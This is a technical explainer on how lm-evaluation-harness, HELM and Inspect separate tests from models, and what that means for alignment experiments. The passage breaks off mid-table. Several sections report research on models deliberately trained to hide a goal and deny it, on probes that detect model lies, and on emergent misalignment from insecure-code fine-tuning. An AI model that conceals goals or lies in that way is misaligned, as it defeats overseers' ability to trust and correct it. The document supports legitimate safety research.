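# Design lessons for alignment experiments from lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect

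## What is an evaluation harness, and which alignment experiments does it leave out?

An evaluation harness is software that runs a set of tests on any language model it supports and records the results in one format. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. The harness connects two collections of code. The first contains tasks. Each task defines one test, including its data, how it builds prompts, and a scorer that turns a model's answer into a score. The second contains model backends, each of which runs one kind of model, either on the researcher's own machines or through a company's API (a service that answers requests over the internet). The researcher chooses a task and a model, and the harness sends the prompts to the model and scores its answers.

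EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect are three widely used evaluation harnesses. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what people intend and how to make them do so, run many tests on harnesses like these. Some of their experiments don't fit because they require reading the numbers inside a model as it runs, or training the model and seeing what changed.

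### Why people built harnesses

A research group that invents a test usually publishes code for it, but the code is often suited to the group's own models, so everyone else has to rewrite it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares the result to a game of telephone, because each team passes on a slightly altered version and undocumented details get lost.

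Details such as the prompt format can decide the result. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from EleutherAI, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that nearly all have four possible answers. When they scored each answer as a continuation of the question, the model got 72.4% right. When the prompt listed the answers with letters and the model had to pick a letter, it got 26.5%, which is about what guessing would give. They write that if the lettered format had been standard, the field could plausibly have blamed the model's training data for a problem caused by the format.

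Published test results were also incomplete. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed published results for more than 40 models and found that the average model had results on only 17.9% of the paper's 16 core tests. The original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, reported results on none of the same datasets.

A shared interface reduces the code needed to run many tests on many models. Suppose a laboratory has 30 tests and 8 models. If every test needs its own code for every model, someone has to write 30 × 8 = 240 integrations. If each test and each model connects once to a shared interface, the number is 30 + 8 = 38, and a ninth model needs one new integration instead of 30. Real teams avoid writing all 240 by copying and adapting each other's code, but unintended changes can accumulate with each copy.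 A shared interface only saves this work if it can carry everything a test needs from the model.

### The three frameworks

EleutherAI, an open research group, has maintained lm-evaluation-harness since at least 2021. Biderman and colleagues, who develop it, call it an "orchestration" library. It is meant to run any test on any model reliably and leaves users to decide which tests matter, but each task comes with default settings that follow common practice for running it. According to the project's page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, it includes over 60 standard academic benchmarks and powers the Open LLM Leaderboard of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, published version 0.4.12 in May 2026, and a preview of a heavily reworked version 0.5 is available.

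HELM, by contrast, began with a decision about what to measure. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released it in November 2022 along with the paper by Liang and colleagues. They first drew up a taxonomy of possible uses of language models, called scenarios, and of qualities one might want in a model. From these they chose 42 scenarios and seven kinds of metric, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity, and tested 30 models under the same conditions. The taxonomy also made it easier to see what they had left out, such as languages other than English. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. The code grew into a general framework, which has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

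Inspect is the youngest of the three and the only one from a government. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released it as open source on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) gave the aim as a consistent approach to safety testing that companies, academics and other governments could share. The Institute now develops it with Meridian Labs, the company of Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. The documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations and over 20 model providers. Much of it covers agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line, and the sandboxes that contain them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, built its own evaluation platform on Inspect. According to the AI Security Institute's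 *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, dropped its in-house framework for Inspect after a three-month trial, citing Inspect's secure sandboxes and interpretability tooling. Ten new versions of Inspect came out between 3 and 26 September 2026.

### What is inside the model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights and the input, so they change with each prompt.

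Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the input in a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, recorded it in Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. Each token position in that model yields 94 snapshots of the vector, one per layer, and each snapshot contains 4,096 numbers.

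The model uses its last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. Harnesses use the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, to score multiple-choice questions without asking the model to write anything. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the whole answer has probability 0.1 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. The harness computes this for each answer option and takes the one with the highest log-probability as the model's choice. Log-probabilities show only a little more than the model's text does, but many commercial APIs hide them or restrict access to them, as Biderman and colleagues point out.

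Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, which changes its weights. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved during or at the end of training. Because large models take a lot of compute to retrain and a lot of space to store, researchers often train a LoRA adapter instead, which is a small set of extra weights, and keep the original weights frozen. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-32 adapter adds to it the product of a 4,096 by 32 matrix and a 32 by 4,096 matrix, so only 262,144 numbers are trained, or 1.6% as many. Several adapters can share one copy of the base model.

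### Three kinds of experiment

What an experiment needs from the model decides whether a harness can run it.

A harness handles text-only experiments well, meaning those that send prompts and score the replies. These include the long agent tasks that Inspect specialises in. Tests that use log-probabilities also fit, since Biderman and colleagues designed their interface around models that take a string and return a string or a probability. Most of this work can be done through an API, without access to the weights.

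Activation experiments read or change a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from activations, such as whether the model is lying. A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Both require the weights on a machine the researcher controls, and code that refers to the right place in that model's architecture.

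Weight-update experiments train a model and then test it, so they need somewhere to store checkpoints. They nearly always involve several versions of a model, because the finding is a difference between versions. Being able to train a model does not guarantee access to its activations. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned two GPT models through OpenAI's API, which did not give them the weights, so they had to use Qwen3 to study activations.

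The boundary is slightly blurred, because EleutherAI's harness can load a LoRA adapter or a partly trained checkpoint, and since March 2025 it can apply steering vectors to models in Hugging Face's format. But someone has to produce the adapter or vector elsewhere first, and the harness's core requests still return only either newly written text or the probability of a given text. None of them returns the residual stream or starts a training run.

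### A deception probe

One activation experiment will serve as a running example: fit a probe that detects lies, and check how well it works. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define the target narrowly, as a statement that the model believes is false. The simplest tool for the job is a linear probe, a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token. If *h* is that vector, the probe computes

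*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *p* is the estimated probability of a lie. The experimenter runs the model over transcripts that already carry the label "lie" or "honest", saves *h* for each one, finds the *w* and *b* that best separate the two groups, and then tries the probe on transcripts it has not seen. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts for this purpose.

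Another language model can often detect a lie by reading the transcript, but not when the lie leaves no trace in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues constructed such a case with two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Both models deny having a certain hidden goal, but one of them does have it, so only its denial is a lie. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a judge that sees only the text cannot tell which model is lying. A probe that read the models' activations told them apart with an AUC of 99.5%, meaning that it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer 99.5% of the time. That probe was a small transformer reading many layers and tokens, so a linear probe may not do as well. Earlier work on the same kind of hidden goal had found probes ineffective.

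### A fine-tuning experiment with two arms

The other running example is emergent misalignment, the finding that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In the best-known version, the data is code with security holes. Costa and Vicente ran this experiment on four models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code (the treated arm) and another copy, by the same recipe, on secure code (the control arm). They then asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. The last two columns below show the apparent damage, first relative to the original model and then relative to the control.

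| Model | Original | Control (secure code) | Treated (insecure code) | Drop from original | Drop from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.4 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 25.5 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 32.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 35.3 | 30.0 |

Qwen3 loses 32 points when fine-tuned on insecure code, but its control arm, fine-tuned on harmless code, also loses 11. Those 11 points therefore come from the fine-tuning recipe rather than the insecure code. Without controls, Qwen3 would seem to lose more than GPT-4o, but relative to the controls it loses less. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) defines emergent misalignment using the same comparison, so a model shows it only if its treated and control arms differ significantly.

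An experiment like this can need training, grading and access to a model's internals. Costa and Vicente trained the Qwen3 arms as LoRA adapters, graded the text those models generated, and then compared their residual streams with those of the original model.

### Why have both ready for each new model

Results of both kinds often don't hold from one model to the next. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, training each arm with two random seeds. Only two of the 12, both above 200 billion parameters (weights), showed the effect on both seeds, and three more showed it on one. Anyone who had tested only a small model would probably have concluded that the effect didn't exist. Similarly, *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025) found that linear probes for deception did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80%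 accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason.

When a new model finishes training, nobody knows whether the lie detector works on it, or whether training on insecure code corrupts it, until someone runs the experiment. If the code was written for the previous model, someone has to adapt it again, and each adaptation can lose a detail of the original experiment.

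Speed may also matter. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues for doing the technical preparation before the period when AI systems can do large parts of safety research themselves, in many thousands of copies. Experiments that already run on any supported model seem like a sensible part of that preparation, since neither people nor AI systems would have to rebuild them during that period.

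## How do the three frameworks keep the test separate from the model?

Each framework defines a fixed format for the requests a test sends to a model. The task's code builds requests in this format without referring to any particular model, and the backend's code answers them without referring to any particular test. The format limits what an experiment can get back from a model. lm-evaluation-harness has the most restrictive format and Inspect has the least restrictive.

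The question comes from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It asks for the degree of the field extension Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q and offers A) 0, B) 4, C) 2 and D) 6. The right answer is B. The UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* page uses the question as sample data for Inspect, and the other two frameworks also include MMLU.

### One question in lm-evaluation-harness

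A task in lm-evaluation-harness is usually a short file in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. The file names a dataset and supplies templates that turn each row, called a document, into text. *TaskConfig* lists all the available fields, and three matter most here. `doc_to_text` builds the prompt, `doc_to_choice` lists the possible answers, and `doc_to_target` gives the correct one. For the algebra question, the prompt could contain the question, the four lettered options on separate lines, and the word "Answer:".

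The harness then builds requests called Instances. A multiple-choice task produces one Instance per option, so this question produces four. Each contains the same prompt and a different continuation: " A", " B", " C" or " D". The backend returns the log-probability of the continuation and whether the model would have generated it by always choosing the most probable next token. If the four log-probabilities are −2.1, −0.4, −2.8 and −2.4, B has the highest and the model gets the question right.

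According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Model Backend*, every backend must supply three methods:

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `loglikelihood` | A context and a continuation | The continuation's log-probability, and the yes or no described above |
| `loglikelihood_rolling` | One text | The log-probability of the whole text |
| `generate_until` | A prompt, with settings such as stop sequences | The text that the model writes |

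Researchers use `loglikelihood_rolling` to measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, which may be longer than the model can process at once. lm-evaluation-harness's *LM Base Class* gives an example with ten tokens and a model that takes four at a time. The backend splits the text into three chunks and predicts each token exactly once. The last chunk has only two tokens left to predict, but the backend still feeds the model four so that both predictions have as much context as possible.

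Once someone has written these three methods for a new kind of model, the existing text tasks can run on it unchanged.

The responses then go through any filters and a scorer. The algebra question needs no filter, because the backend has already returned numbers. When the model writes out its answer, a filter can, for example, extract the final number from a page of working. One task can define several filter pipelines that apply separately to the same responses, so a single run can give both a strict score and a score based on a majority vote over 64 attempts. The scorer compares each filtered response with the correct answer, combines repeated attempts at the same question, and averages over all the questions.

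The prompt's layout can also be a named setting. lm-evaluation-harness's *Concepts & Architecture* describes formats called `cloze`, `generate` and `mcqa`, which produces lettered options. A researcher can pick one on the command line by adding it to the task's name, as in `arc_easy@cloze`. The layout alone can determine a model's score, so it helps to show it in the test's name instead of only in a template.

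### One question in HELM

In HELM, the researcher starts with a short string called a run entry, such as `mmlu:subject=abstract_algebra,model=openai/gpt2`. The part before the colon selects a function that builds a run specification, and `subject` is an argument to that function. `model` instead calls what HELM's *Run Entries* describes as a run expander, which takes one run specification and returns any number of modified copies. With `model=text`, it returns a copy for every text model in HELM's configuration files. The function that defines the test can therefore leave the choice of models to the expander.

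Liang and colleagues define a run by its scenario, method of adaptation, and metric. The code has a component for each of these, and a fourth component, the Executor, contacts the model.

The Scenario downloads the data and produces the questions, each with its possible answers and a tag on the correct one. (HELM calls each question an Instance, but lm-evaluation-harness uses that word for a request.) An optional step adds altered copies, for example with every space replaced by five spaces, to test whether small text changes affect the model. The Adapter then turns each question into one or more requests, which contain the prompt and settings such as temperature. The Executor sends the requests through a Client, HELM's name for a model backend, and collects the completions and their log-probabilities. The Metric computes statistics from these. In illustrative results from Liang and colleagues,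 exact-match accuracy is 0.571 on the original questions and 0.551 when the metric also takes altered copies into account.

HELM differs from lm-evaluation-harness mainly in that the prompt belongs to the Adapter rather than the dataset. A schema published by Stanford NLP shows that the adapter's specification has fields for the text before each question, such as "Question:", and the text before each option. The same way of prompting can therefore serve many scenarios, which is how Liang and colleagues could give every model five worked examples across the whole benchmark.

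This approach has a drawback, because HELM originally built adapters from a fixed list of methods. A proposal in the HELM repository includes examples of text-only tests that didn't fit the list. Tests that compare two nearly identical sentences, such as BLiMP, may need two requests per question. Other tests use a model to write new questions during the run, so they have no fixed dataset to adapt.

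HELM also divides its code into three groups. Specifications are the settings the researcher chooses, such as which adapter to use. States are the data the run produces, such as requests and responses. Controllers, such as the Adapter and Executor, contain the program logic. HELM can save specifications and states to disk, but not controllers. HELM's *Code Structure*, which is marked as out of date, uses these names. HELM's *Evaluation Run Lifecycle* makes the same division but calls states "data objects" and controllers "code objects".

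The division works well for a test that reads settings and produces results. A deception probe is harder to classify because it is a result of the run that trains it and a setting of every later run that uses it.

### Choosing the client late

A HELM run specification covers everything about the run except how to reach the model. For that, it gives only the name of a model deployment. HELM looks up the name in the user's configuration files when the run starts, an approach programmers call late binding.

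The configuration entry for a deployment names the model, its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the longest input it accepts, and the client with its arguments. One model can have several deployments. HELM's *Adding New Models* gives the example of Google's Gemma 2 9B, which users can reach through the company Together AI or run on their own machine. A researcher without a suitable computer can use Together AI, and a laboratory with an unreleased checkpoint can add an entry that points to a folder on its own disk, both without changing the test.

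The same freedom means a run specification doesn't fully determine the model. The client's arguments can include the model's revision, its numerical precision, and whether to load the weights in 8-bit form, which saves memory by rounding them. Two laboratories could use identical run specifications and the same deployment name while only one of them runs rounded weights. An older version of the HELM documentation says that results can differ between deployments, and gives the example of GPT-J-6B, which had three.

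Rounding a model's weights often has little effect on a multiple-choice score. A probe, however, reads the activations directly, and rounding slightly changes every one. The probe might still work, but the experimenter would want to know which version of the model produced the results, and the run specification alone doesn't record it.

### One question in Inspect

An Inspect task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. For the algebra question, a short function converts the dataset row into a `Sample` with the question, the four options and the target letter B. The `multiple_choice()` solver labels the options with letters, puts them and the question into a prompt template, and calls the model, which writes its answer as ordinary text. The `choice()` scorer then checks whether the model chose B.

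Inspect's measurement differs slightly from lm-evaluation-harness's. lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of four letters, so every model ends up with one of the four. In Inspect, the model has to write its choice in a form that the software can read, and an optional setting lets it reason first. A model with no training in following instructions might do much better in lm-evaluation-harness, while a model that benefits from reasoning might do better in Inspect.

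An Inspect solver is a Python function that receives the conversation so far and a `generate` function that calls the model, and it can run any other code around that call. The built-in `self_critique()` solver, for example, sends the model's answer to a second model for criticism, adds the criticism to the conversation and has the original model try again. Other solvers run agents with tools over many turns. HELM defines the ways of adapting a question in advance, whereas an Inspect user can write a new one inside the task.

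The model's side is simpler. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model APIs* page, a new provider (Inspect's name for a model backend) needs one main method, also called `generate`. The method takes a list of chat messages, the available tools, a rule about whether the model must use them, and generation settings such as temperature. It returns a `ModelOutput`, which holds the model's reply and a field for extra data, where a few providers put activations.

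Developers can publish model providers for Inspect in their own Python packages. They register the package through a standard Python entry point, and Inspect loads it before looking up the model's name. A provider named `custom` then works like a built-in one, as in `inspect eval ctf.py --model custom/my-model`. In the lm-evaluation-harness guide, developers instead copy the whole repository and add a file to it. This is a small job, but they must then keep their modified copy up to date.

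Keeping tasks and models in separate packages lets Hawk, METR's Inspect-based platform, run every combination of the two. METR's *Running Evaluations* gives an example configuration with one part for a package of tasks, fixed to an exact version of its code, and another for a package of models.

### Model roles

Many alignment tests use more than one model. In the emergent-misalignment experiment, GPT-4o graded the answers of every fine-tuned model. If the test's code named GPT-4o directly, changing the grader would mean editing the test.

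Inspect solves this with model roles. The task's code refers to "the grader", and the researcher chooses which model fills that role for each run, for example with `--model-role grader=google/gemini-3.6-flash`. Tasks can define any roles they need. Safety-research's *API Reference* describes an alignment auditing agent with two roles, an auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour and a target that it tests. A researcher can change the target model and keep the auditor the same, or keep the target and change the auditor to find out how much the results depend on the auditor.

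A role can also hold several models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Using Models* page, when a role lists several graders, each grades independently and the majority decides. With an even number of graders, a tie goes to the grader earliest in the list, so an odd number is better.

Inspect's default grader is risky for alignment work. If nobody assigns a model to the grader role, Inspect uses the model under test, so each model grades its own answers. If a researcher ran the insecure-code experiment this way, the treated and control models would each judge whether their own answers were aligned, and the difference between their scores would mix a change in behaviour with a change in grading. A task's author can prevent this by naming a default grader in the code, though the person running the test can still override it.

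Roles take effect only when the evaluation starts, so code that runs while Python is constructing the task can't access them. The Institute therefore advises looking up the grader inside the function that scores each answer, not in the setup code around it.

### What each interface allows

The table compares the three interfaces by what can pass through them.

| | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect |
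|---|---|---|---|
| What a task may request | The log-probability of a continuation or a whole text, or newly written text | Completions for the prompts that its adapter builds | Any series of model calls, including tool use and calls to other models |
| What a backend must return | A number with a yes or no, or a string | Completions, with log-probabilities where available | A reply, with optional extra data |
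| Where prompt formatting lives | In the task's templates | In the adapter's specification | In the solver |
| Where chat formatting lives | In the backend | In the client | In the provider or the company's API |

The narrow interface of lm-evaluation-harness leaves little to implement in a backend and gives the backend's output an exact meaning, so a developer can test a new backend against an old one on the same strings. Inspect's interface allows far more kinds of experiment, but two providers can both follow it and still treat the same request differently.

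### Chat templates

The last row of the table shows where the separation first fails. Models trained for conversation are trained on text with special markers that show where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. A chat template inserts these markers, and each family of models has its own. A task can't contain the template without becoming specific to one family, so the backend adds it, and the model receives text that isn't in the test.

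In lm-evaluation-harness, every backend must supply three methods. To apply a chat template, it needs three more, which name the tokenizer, return the template and apply it to a conversation. The researcher also has to switch the template on. If it is off, the harness logs a warning and sends the prompt as plain text, which a chat model may answer worse.

A missing template causes a less obvious problem, because the run still finishes and produces a score. If the tokenizer has no template of its own, lm-evaluation-harness can fall back on a generic one. It displays a warning that this is "very error-prone", because models have often been trained with a different template.

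For local Hugging Face models, Inspect uses the tokenizer's own template if there is one, and the researcher can replace it or turn it off. Turning it off doesn't always work with vLLM, a program many researchers use to serve open models quickly to many requests at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* page explains that the option works only if Inspect started the vLLM server itself. If the server was already running, whoever started it chose the template, and the option has no effect.

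HELM has two vLLM clients, one for chat models and one for others. The user picks between them in the deployment's configuration, which is outside the run specification, so the record of the test can be identical for runs with and without chat markers.

Sending every model the same characters would put chat models in a format they weren't trained on, but giving each model its own template makes the inputs differ. For text tests, using each model's own template usually better approximates normal use. In an experiment on activations, the template's markers are additional tokens with their own activations, and the experimenter has to decide whether to include them.

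### Log-probabilities that never arrive

lm-evaluation-harness advises tasks to use log-probabilities in preference to generated text whenever possible. They need no parsing and give the same kind of result from every model. But the UK AI Security Institute lists them among the options that Meta's API for its Muse Spark models doesn't support, and Inspect drops the request with a warning.

Such a model can't return results for the four Instances of the algebra question. The researcher can switch to a format in which the model writes its choice, which the named formats in lm-evaluation-harness make easy. The dataset and the correct answer stay the same, but the new score measures something slightly different, so it shouldn't be reported in the same column as the old one.

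HELM has the same dependence in its metrics. One of them, calibration error, checks whether a model that gives 80% probability to its answers is right 80% of the time. In Liang and colleagues' example, the calibration error is 0.221. This calculation uses the model's probabilities, so a client that returns only text can support the accuracy metric but not calibration error.

### Options that change on the way

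Providers also change the settings that a task requests. Companies keep revising which options their models accept, and Inspect's providers adjust requests so that they don't fail. These examples come from the Institute's pages on models and providers:

| Model | The task requests | The model gets | Warning mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, through Anthropic's API | A temperature | No temperature setting | Yes |
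| GPT-5.5 and later, with reasoning on | A temperature | No temperature setting | Yes |
| Muse Spark | Reasoning turned off | Reasoning left on | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Low reasoning effort | Maximum reasoning effort | No |
| DeepSeek, with thinking on | A compulsory tool call | An optional tool call | No |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. An experiment that samples 30 answers to each question, as the emergent-misalignment experiment did, depends on that randomness. If the temperature setting takes effect for one model but not another, part of the difference between their results may come from the sampling.

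The substitution for Kimi K3 could produce a false finding. Suppose a researcher tests whether more reasoning makes models more honest by running each model at low, medium and high effort. Kimi K3 currently runs at maximum effort every time, so its reasoning effort would not vary. Its three scores would be nearly the same, and the researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that reasoning has no effect on its honesty.

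These adjustments are convenient for getting one score from many models. But when researchers are studying the effect of a setting, an error would be better than a substitution, because they would notice the error before interpreting the results.

### Text and models that the task didn't choose

Some providers add words to the prompt. Not every service supports tool use for every model, so Inspect can emulate it by describing the tools in the prompt and having the model request them in a special format. It does this by default for Llama models on Microsoft's Azure service. The UK AI Security Institute recommends native tool support where it exists, because emulation works with varying success. An agent test on a Llama model with emulated tool use therefore partly measures how well the model works with the emulation.

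Content filters particularly affect alignment tests, which often include harmful requests. Inspect turns Google's adjustable filters off by default so that the model's own behaviour is visible. Meta's filter blocks some prompts before the model can answer, and Inspect records these blocks differently from refusals written by the model. Meta may also restrict a key (the code that identifies a user to the API) that has triggered the filter too often. Streamed requests using that key then return a refusal to every prompt, which could make the model look perfectly cautious in the results.

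A model name can later refer to a different model. DeepSeek retired the name `deepseek-v4-flash` on 10 September 2026, and requests that use it now go to the newer V4.1 Flash. A researcher who repeats an August experiment with the same command will therefore test a different model.

HELM can also shorten a prompt to fit a model's context window. According to HELM's *Adding New Clients*, another page marked as out of date, each deployment has a "window service" with a function for cutting text to fit. A prompt with five worked examples may fit in one model's window but not in another's, so the same adapter specification can produce different prompts.

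### The rule against tokens

lm-evaluation-harness deliberately keeps tokens out of its interface. In its base class for backends, inputs and outputs "should be tokenization-agnostic", so tasks never refer to tokens.

This rule is useful for text tests. Suppose an answer option is " 18". One model's tokenizer may treat it as a single token with log-probability −0.7, while another's may split it into " 1" and "8" with log-probabilities −0.5 and −0.2. The backend adds up the token log-probabilities, so both models return −0.7. The task's author doesn't have to know about either tokenizer, and the comparison between the models is fair.

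Keeping tokens out of the tasks takes some care in the backend. In many tokenizers, a word and the space before it form one token, so "hello" followed by " world" gives different tokens from "hello " followed by "world". By convention, the harness puts the space in the continuation. When the context is empty, the backend uses a special start token because the model needs something to predict from. If a chat template has already inserted a start token, the backend must not add another.

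The rule hides information that an activation experiment needs. To fit the linear deception probe, the experimenter has to specify which token's activations to read. "The last token of the prompt" is ambiguous because it depends on whether the backend applies a chat template. For the algebra question, it may be the colon after "Answer" if there is no template. With a template, it is probably part of the marker that opens the model's turn. The activations at those two positions can be very different.

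Counting positions in the string doesn't solve this, because each tokenizer gives a different count. Splitting the model's answer into tokens again afterwards doesn't solve it either. A model might write "unhappy" as two tokens, "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer turns the finished string into one. Every later position then shifts by one, so a probe meant to read the last word of a lie reads the token next to it.

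Mistakes like this are hard to notice because the code still runs. The probe receives a vector of the right size and returns a probability. Its accuracy drops, and the experimenter may conclude that the new model represents lies differently, when in fact the probe was reading the wrong place. Such mistakes affect a text test much less. One misplaced start token might change a few answers in a benchmark of thousands.

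The token positions do exist inside lm-evaluation-harness. Most of its built-in backends share a class that converts each context and continuation into lists of token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens, and passes them to an internal method. Someone adding activations could work at that level. But the standard methods don't return the IDs, so a task can't use them without breaking the rule.

### Sending token IDs directly

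Inspect can avoid the problem for some models. A task can attach a list of token IDs to a message, and vLLM uses them exactly as given, so the experimenter knows which token is at each position of the input. The UK AI Security Institute documents this for its raw-completion providers, which send a prompt without a chat template.

This solves only part of the problem. These providers accept only a single user message, so an experimenter who wants a realistic conversation has to add the turn markers to the list by hand. vLLM adds no special tokens to such a list, but another server might. The positions are also certain only for the input, but a deception probe often has to read the model's answer.

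Inspect sends the IDs to the model but shows the message's ordinary text in transcripts and passes that text to scorers. The Institute suggests using the decoded prompt as the text, but the experimenter is responsible for making sure it matches the IDs. If it doesn't, a person reading the transcript will see a prompt that the model never received.

The larger problem is that a list of token IDs works with only one tokenizer. The ID for " B" in one family of models may stand for an unrelated word in another. A task that stores IDs can therefore no longer run on every model, and someone has to rebuild the list for each new tokenizer. It is safer to store the text with a description of the position, such as "the last token of the question", and convert both into token IDs when the experiment starts and the model is known.

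## How can results stay comparable when the test or the model changes?

Two models' scores are comparable when both models were run on the same test under the same conditions. Tests with the same benchmark name can differ, because harnesses present the questions in different ways and maintainers keep correcting the harnesses' code. Frameworks handle this mainly with version numbers, which show researchers when an old score is no longer comparable with a new one. Models need versions too, because a company can replace a model without changing its name.

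### How far small choices move a score

The best-known evidence comes from older models, released in 2022 and 2023. Listing lettered options in the prompt reduced GPT-NeoX-20B to guessing on ARC-Easy but helped some other models. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 56.7% for Mixtral-8x7B when they scored each answer as a continuation and 81.3% when the prompt listed lettered options. With the same change, Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. Mixtral's lead over Falcon grew from 16.5 points to 55.4, so no fixed correction can convert scores between formats.

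Separate implementations of one benchmark can differ just as much. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of the MMLU implementations in HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and the benchmark's original code. The three gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently. Averaging over the 57 subjects instead of over all questions can by itself move an MMLU score by several points.

Newer models show the same problem. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, all of a kind used in published evaluations, that varied the option order, prompt format and scoring method. Google's gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%. It came first in 16 set-ups, and qwen3-14b came first in 8. With two prompts that differed only in how they labelled the options, gemma4-31b came first when the labels were letters and qwen3-14b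 came first when they were digits, whatever the option order.

Parupudi also measured how many questions a model still answered correctly when only one part of the set-up varied. On average, models got 60% of the questions right under every option order, 40% under every prompt format and 31% under every scoring method. Scoring therefore mattered most, although only two of the 26 set-ups used log-probabilities. The study did not cover open-ended questions or closed frontier models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a smaller study of six embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, found that choosing prompts to favour one model could put any of the six first.

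Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of this sensitivity on crude scoring. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared standard scoring with a judge, a language model that decides whether each answer matches the correct one. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, using the judge raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 would mean the same order every time). On mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions did about as well as the judge.

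The judge didn't remove the problem on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the same correlation reached only 0.50. When people checked one model's answers to 50 of those questions, just 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. Parupudi doesn't separate wrong answers from answers that the software failed to read, so crude scoring may explain part of those swings as well. Either way, a researcher who wants comparable scores has to keep the prompt and the scorer fixed, including any model used as a judge, since it can change too.

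### A number for scores and a letter for code

Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tasks for Inspect, gives every task a version such as 3-A. Its *Task Versioning* page defines the number as a comparability version, which rises when a change could make old and new scores incomparable. Examples include a new dataset, a reworded prompt, different scoring logic or a bug fix that affects results.

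The letter in a task's version advances when the way of calling the task changes. If a developer renames the parameter `max_toks` to `max_tokens`, commands that use the old name fail, so 3-D becomes 3-E. Adding an option called `shuffle` also advances the letter, because a command that uses it would fail on the older version. The number and letter advance independently and never go back, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A.

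A researcher with old results only has to check whether N has changed. If it hasn't, the old scores are still usable, and at most the command needs editing. Inspect's logs store N as the task version and the full version in the metadata.

The collection's own release number is much less informative. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, a fix to a scorer counts as a patch, the smallest kind of release. Users generally install patches without much thought, but a corrected scorer can change every score on a test.

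N still depends on someone correctly judging whether a change affects results. In April 2026 the maintainers of one task fixed a bug that let simultaneous runs with different processor settings overwrite each other's configuration files. They advanced only the letter, which seems questionable because a run that got the wrong hardware could have scored differently.

N also covers only the task. Anthropic's API has rejected temperature settings since its version of 21 October 2026, so researchers cannot use that API to repeat an older Claude run that set a temperature. N does not reflect this change because no task changed. Inspect's logs list the versions of Inspect and Inspect Evals, which may help a researcher trace such a difference.

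### A longer time limit in MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests AI agents on machine-learning engineering by giving them competitions from the website Kaggle and checking whether they submit a valid entry, beat the median score and earn a medal. On 26 February 2026, its Inspect version changed from 3-A to 4-B. The letter changed because the task gained settings for processors and memory. The number changed because the time limit for each attempt rose to six minutes, and an agent with more time may produce better work.

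Suppose a researcher tests GPT-4o on version 3, upgrades the package and then tests GPT-5 on version 4. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* works through this case with hypothetical scores. The table shows the percentage of valid submissions, with standard errors after the ± sign.

| Model | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
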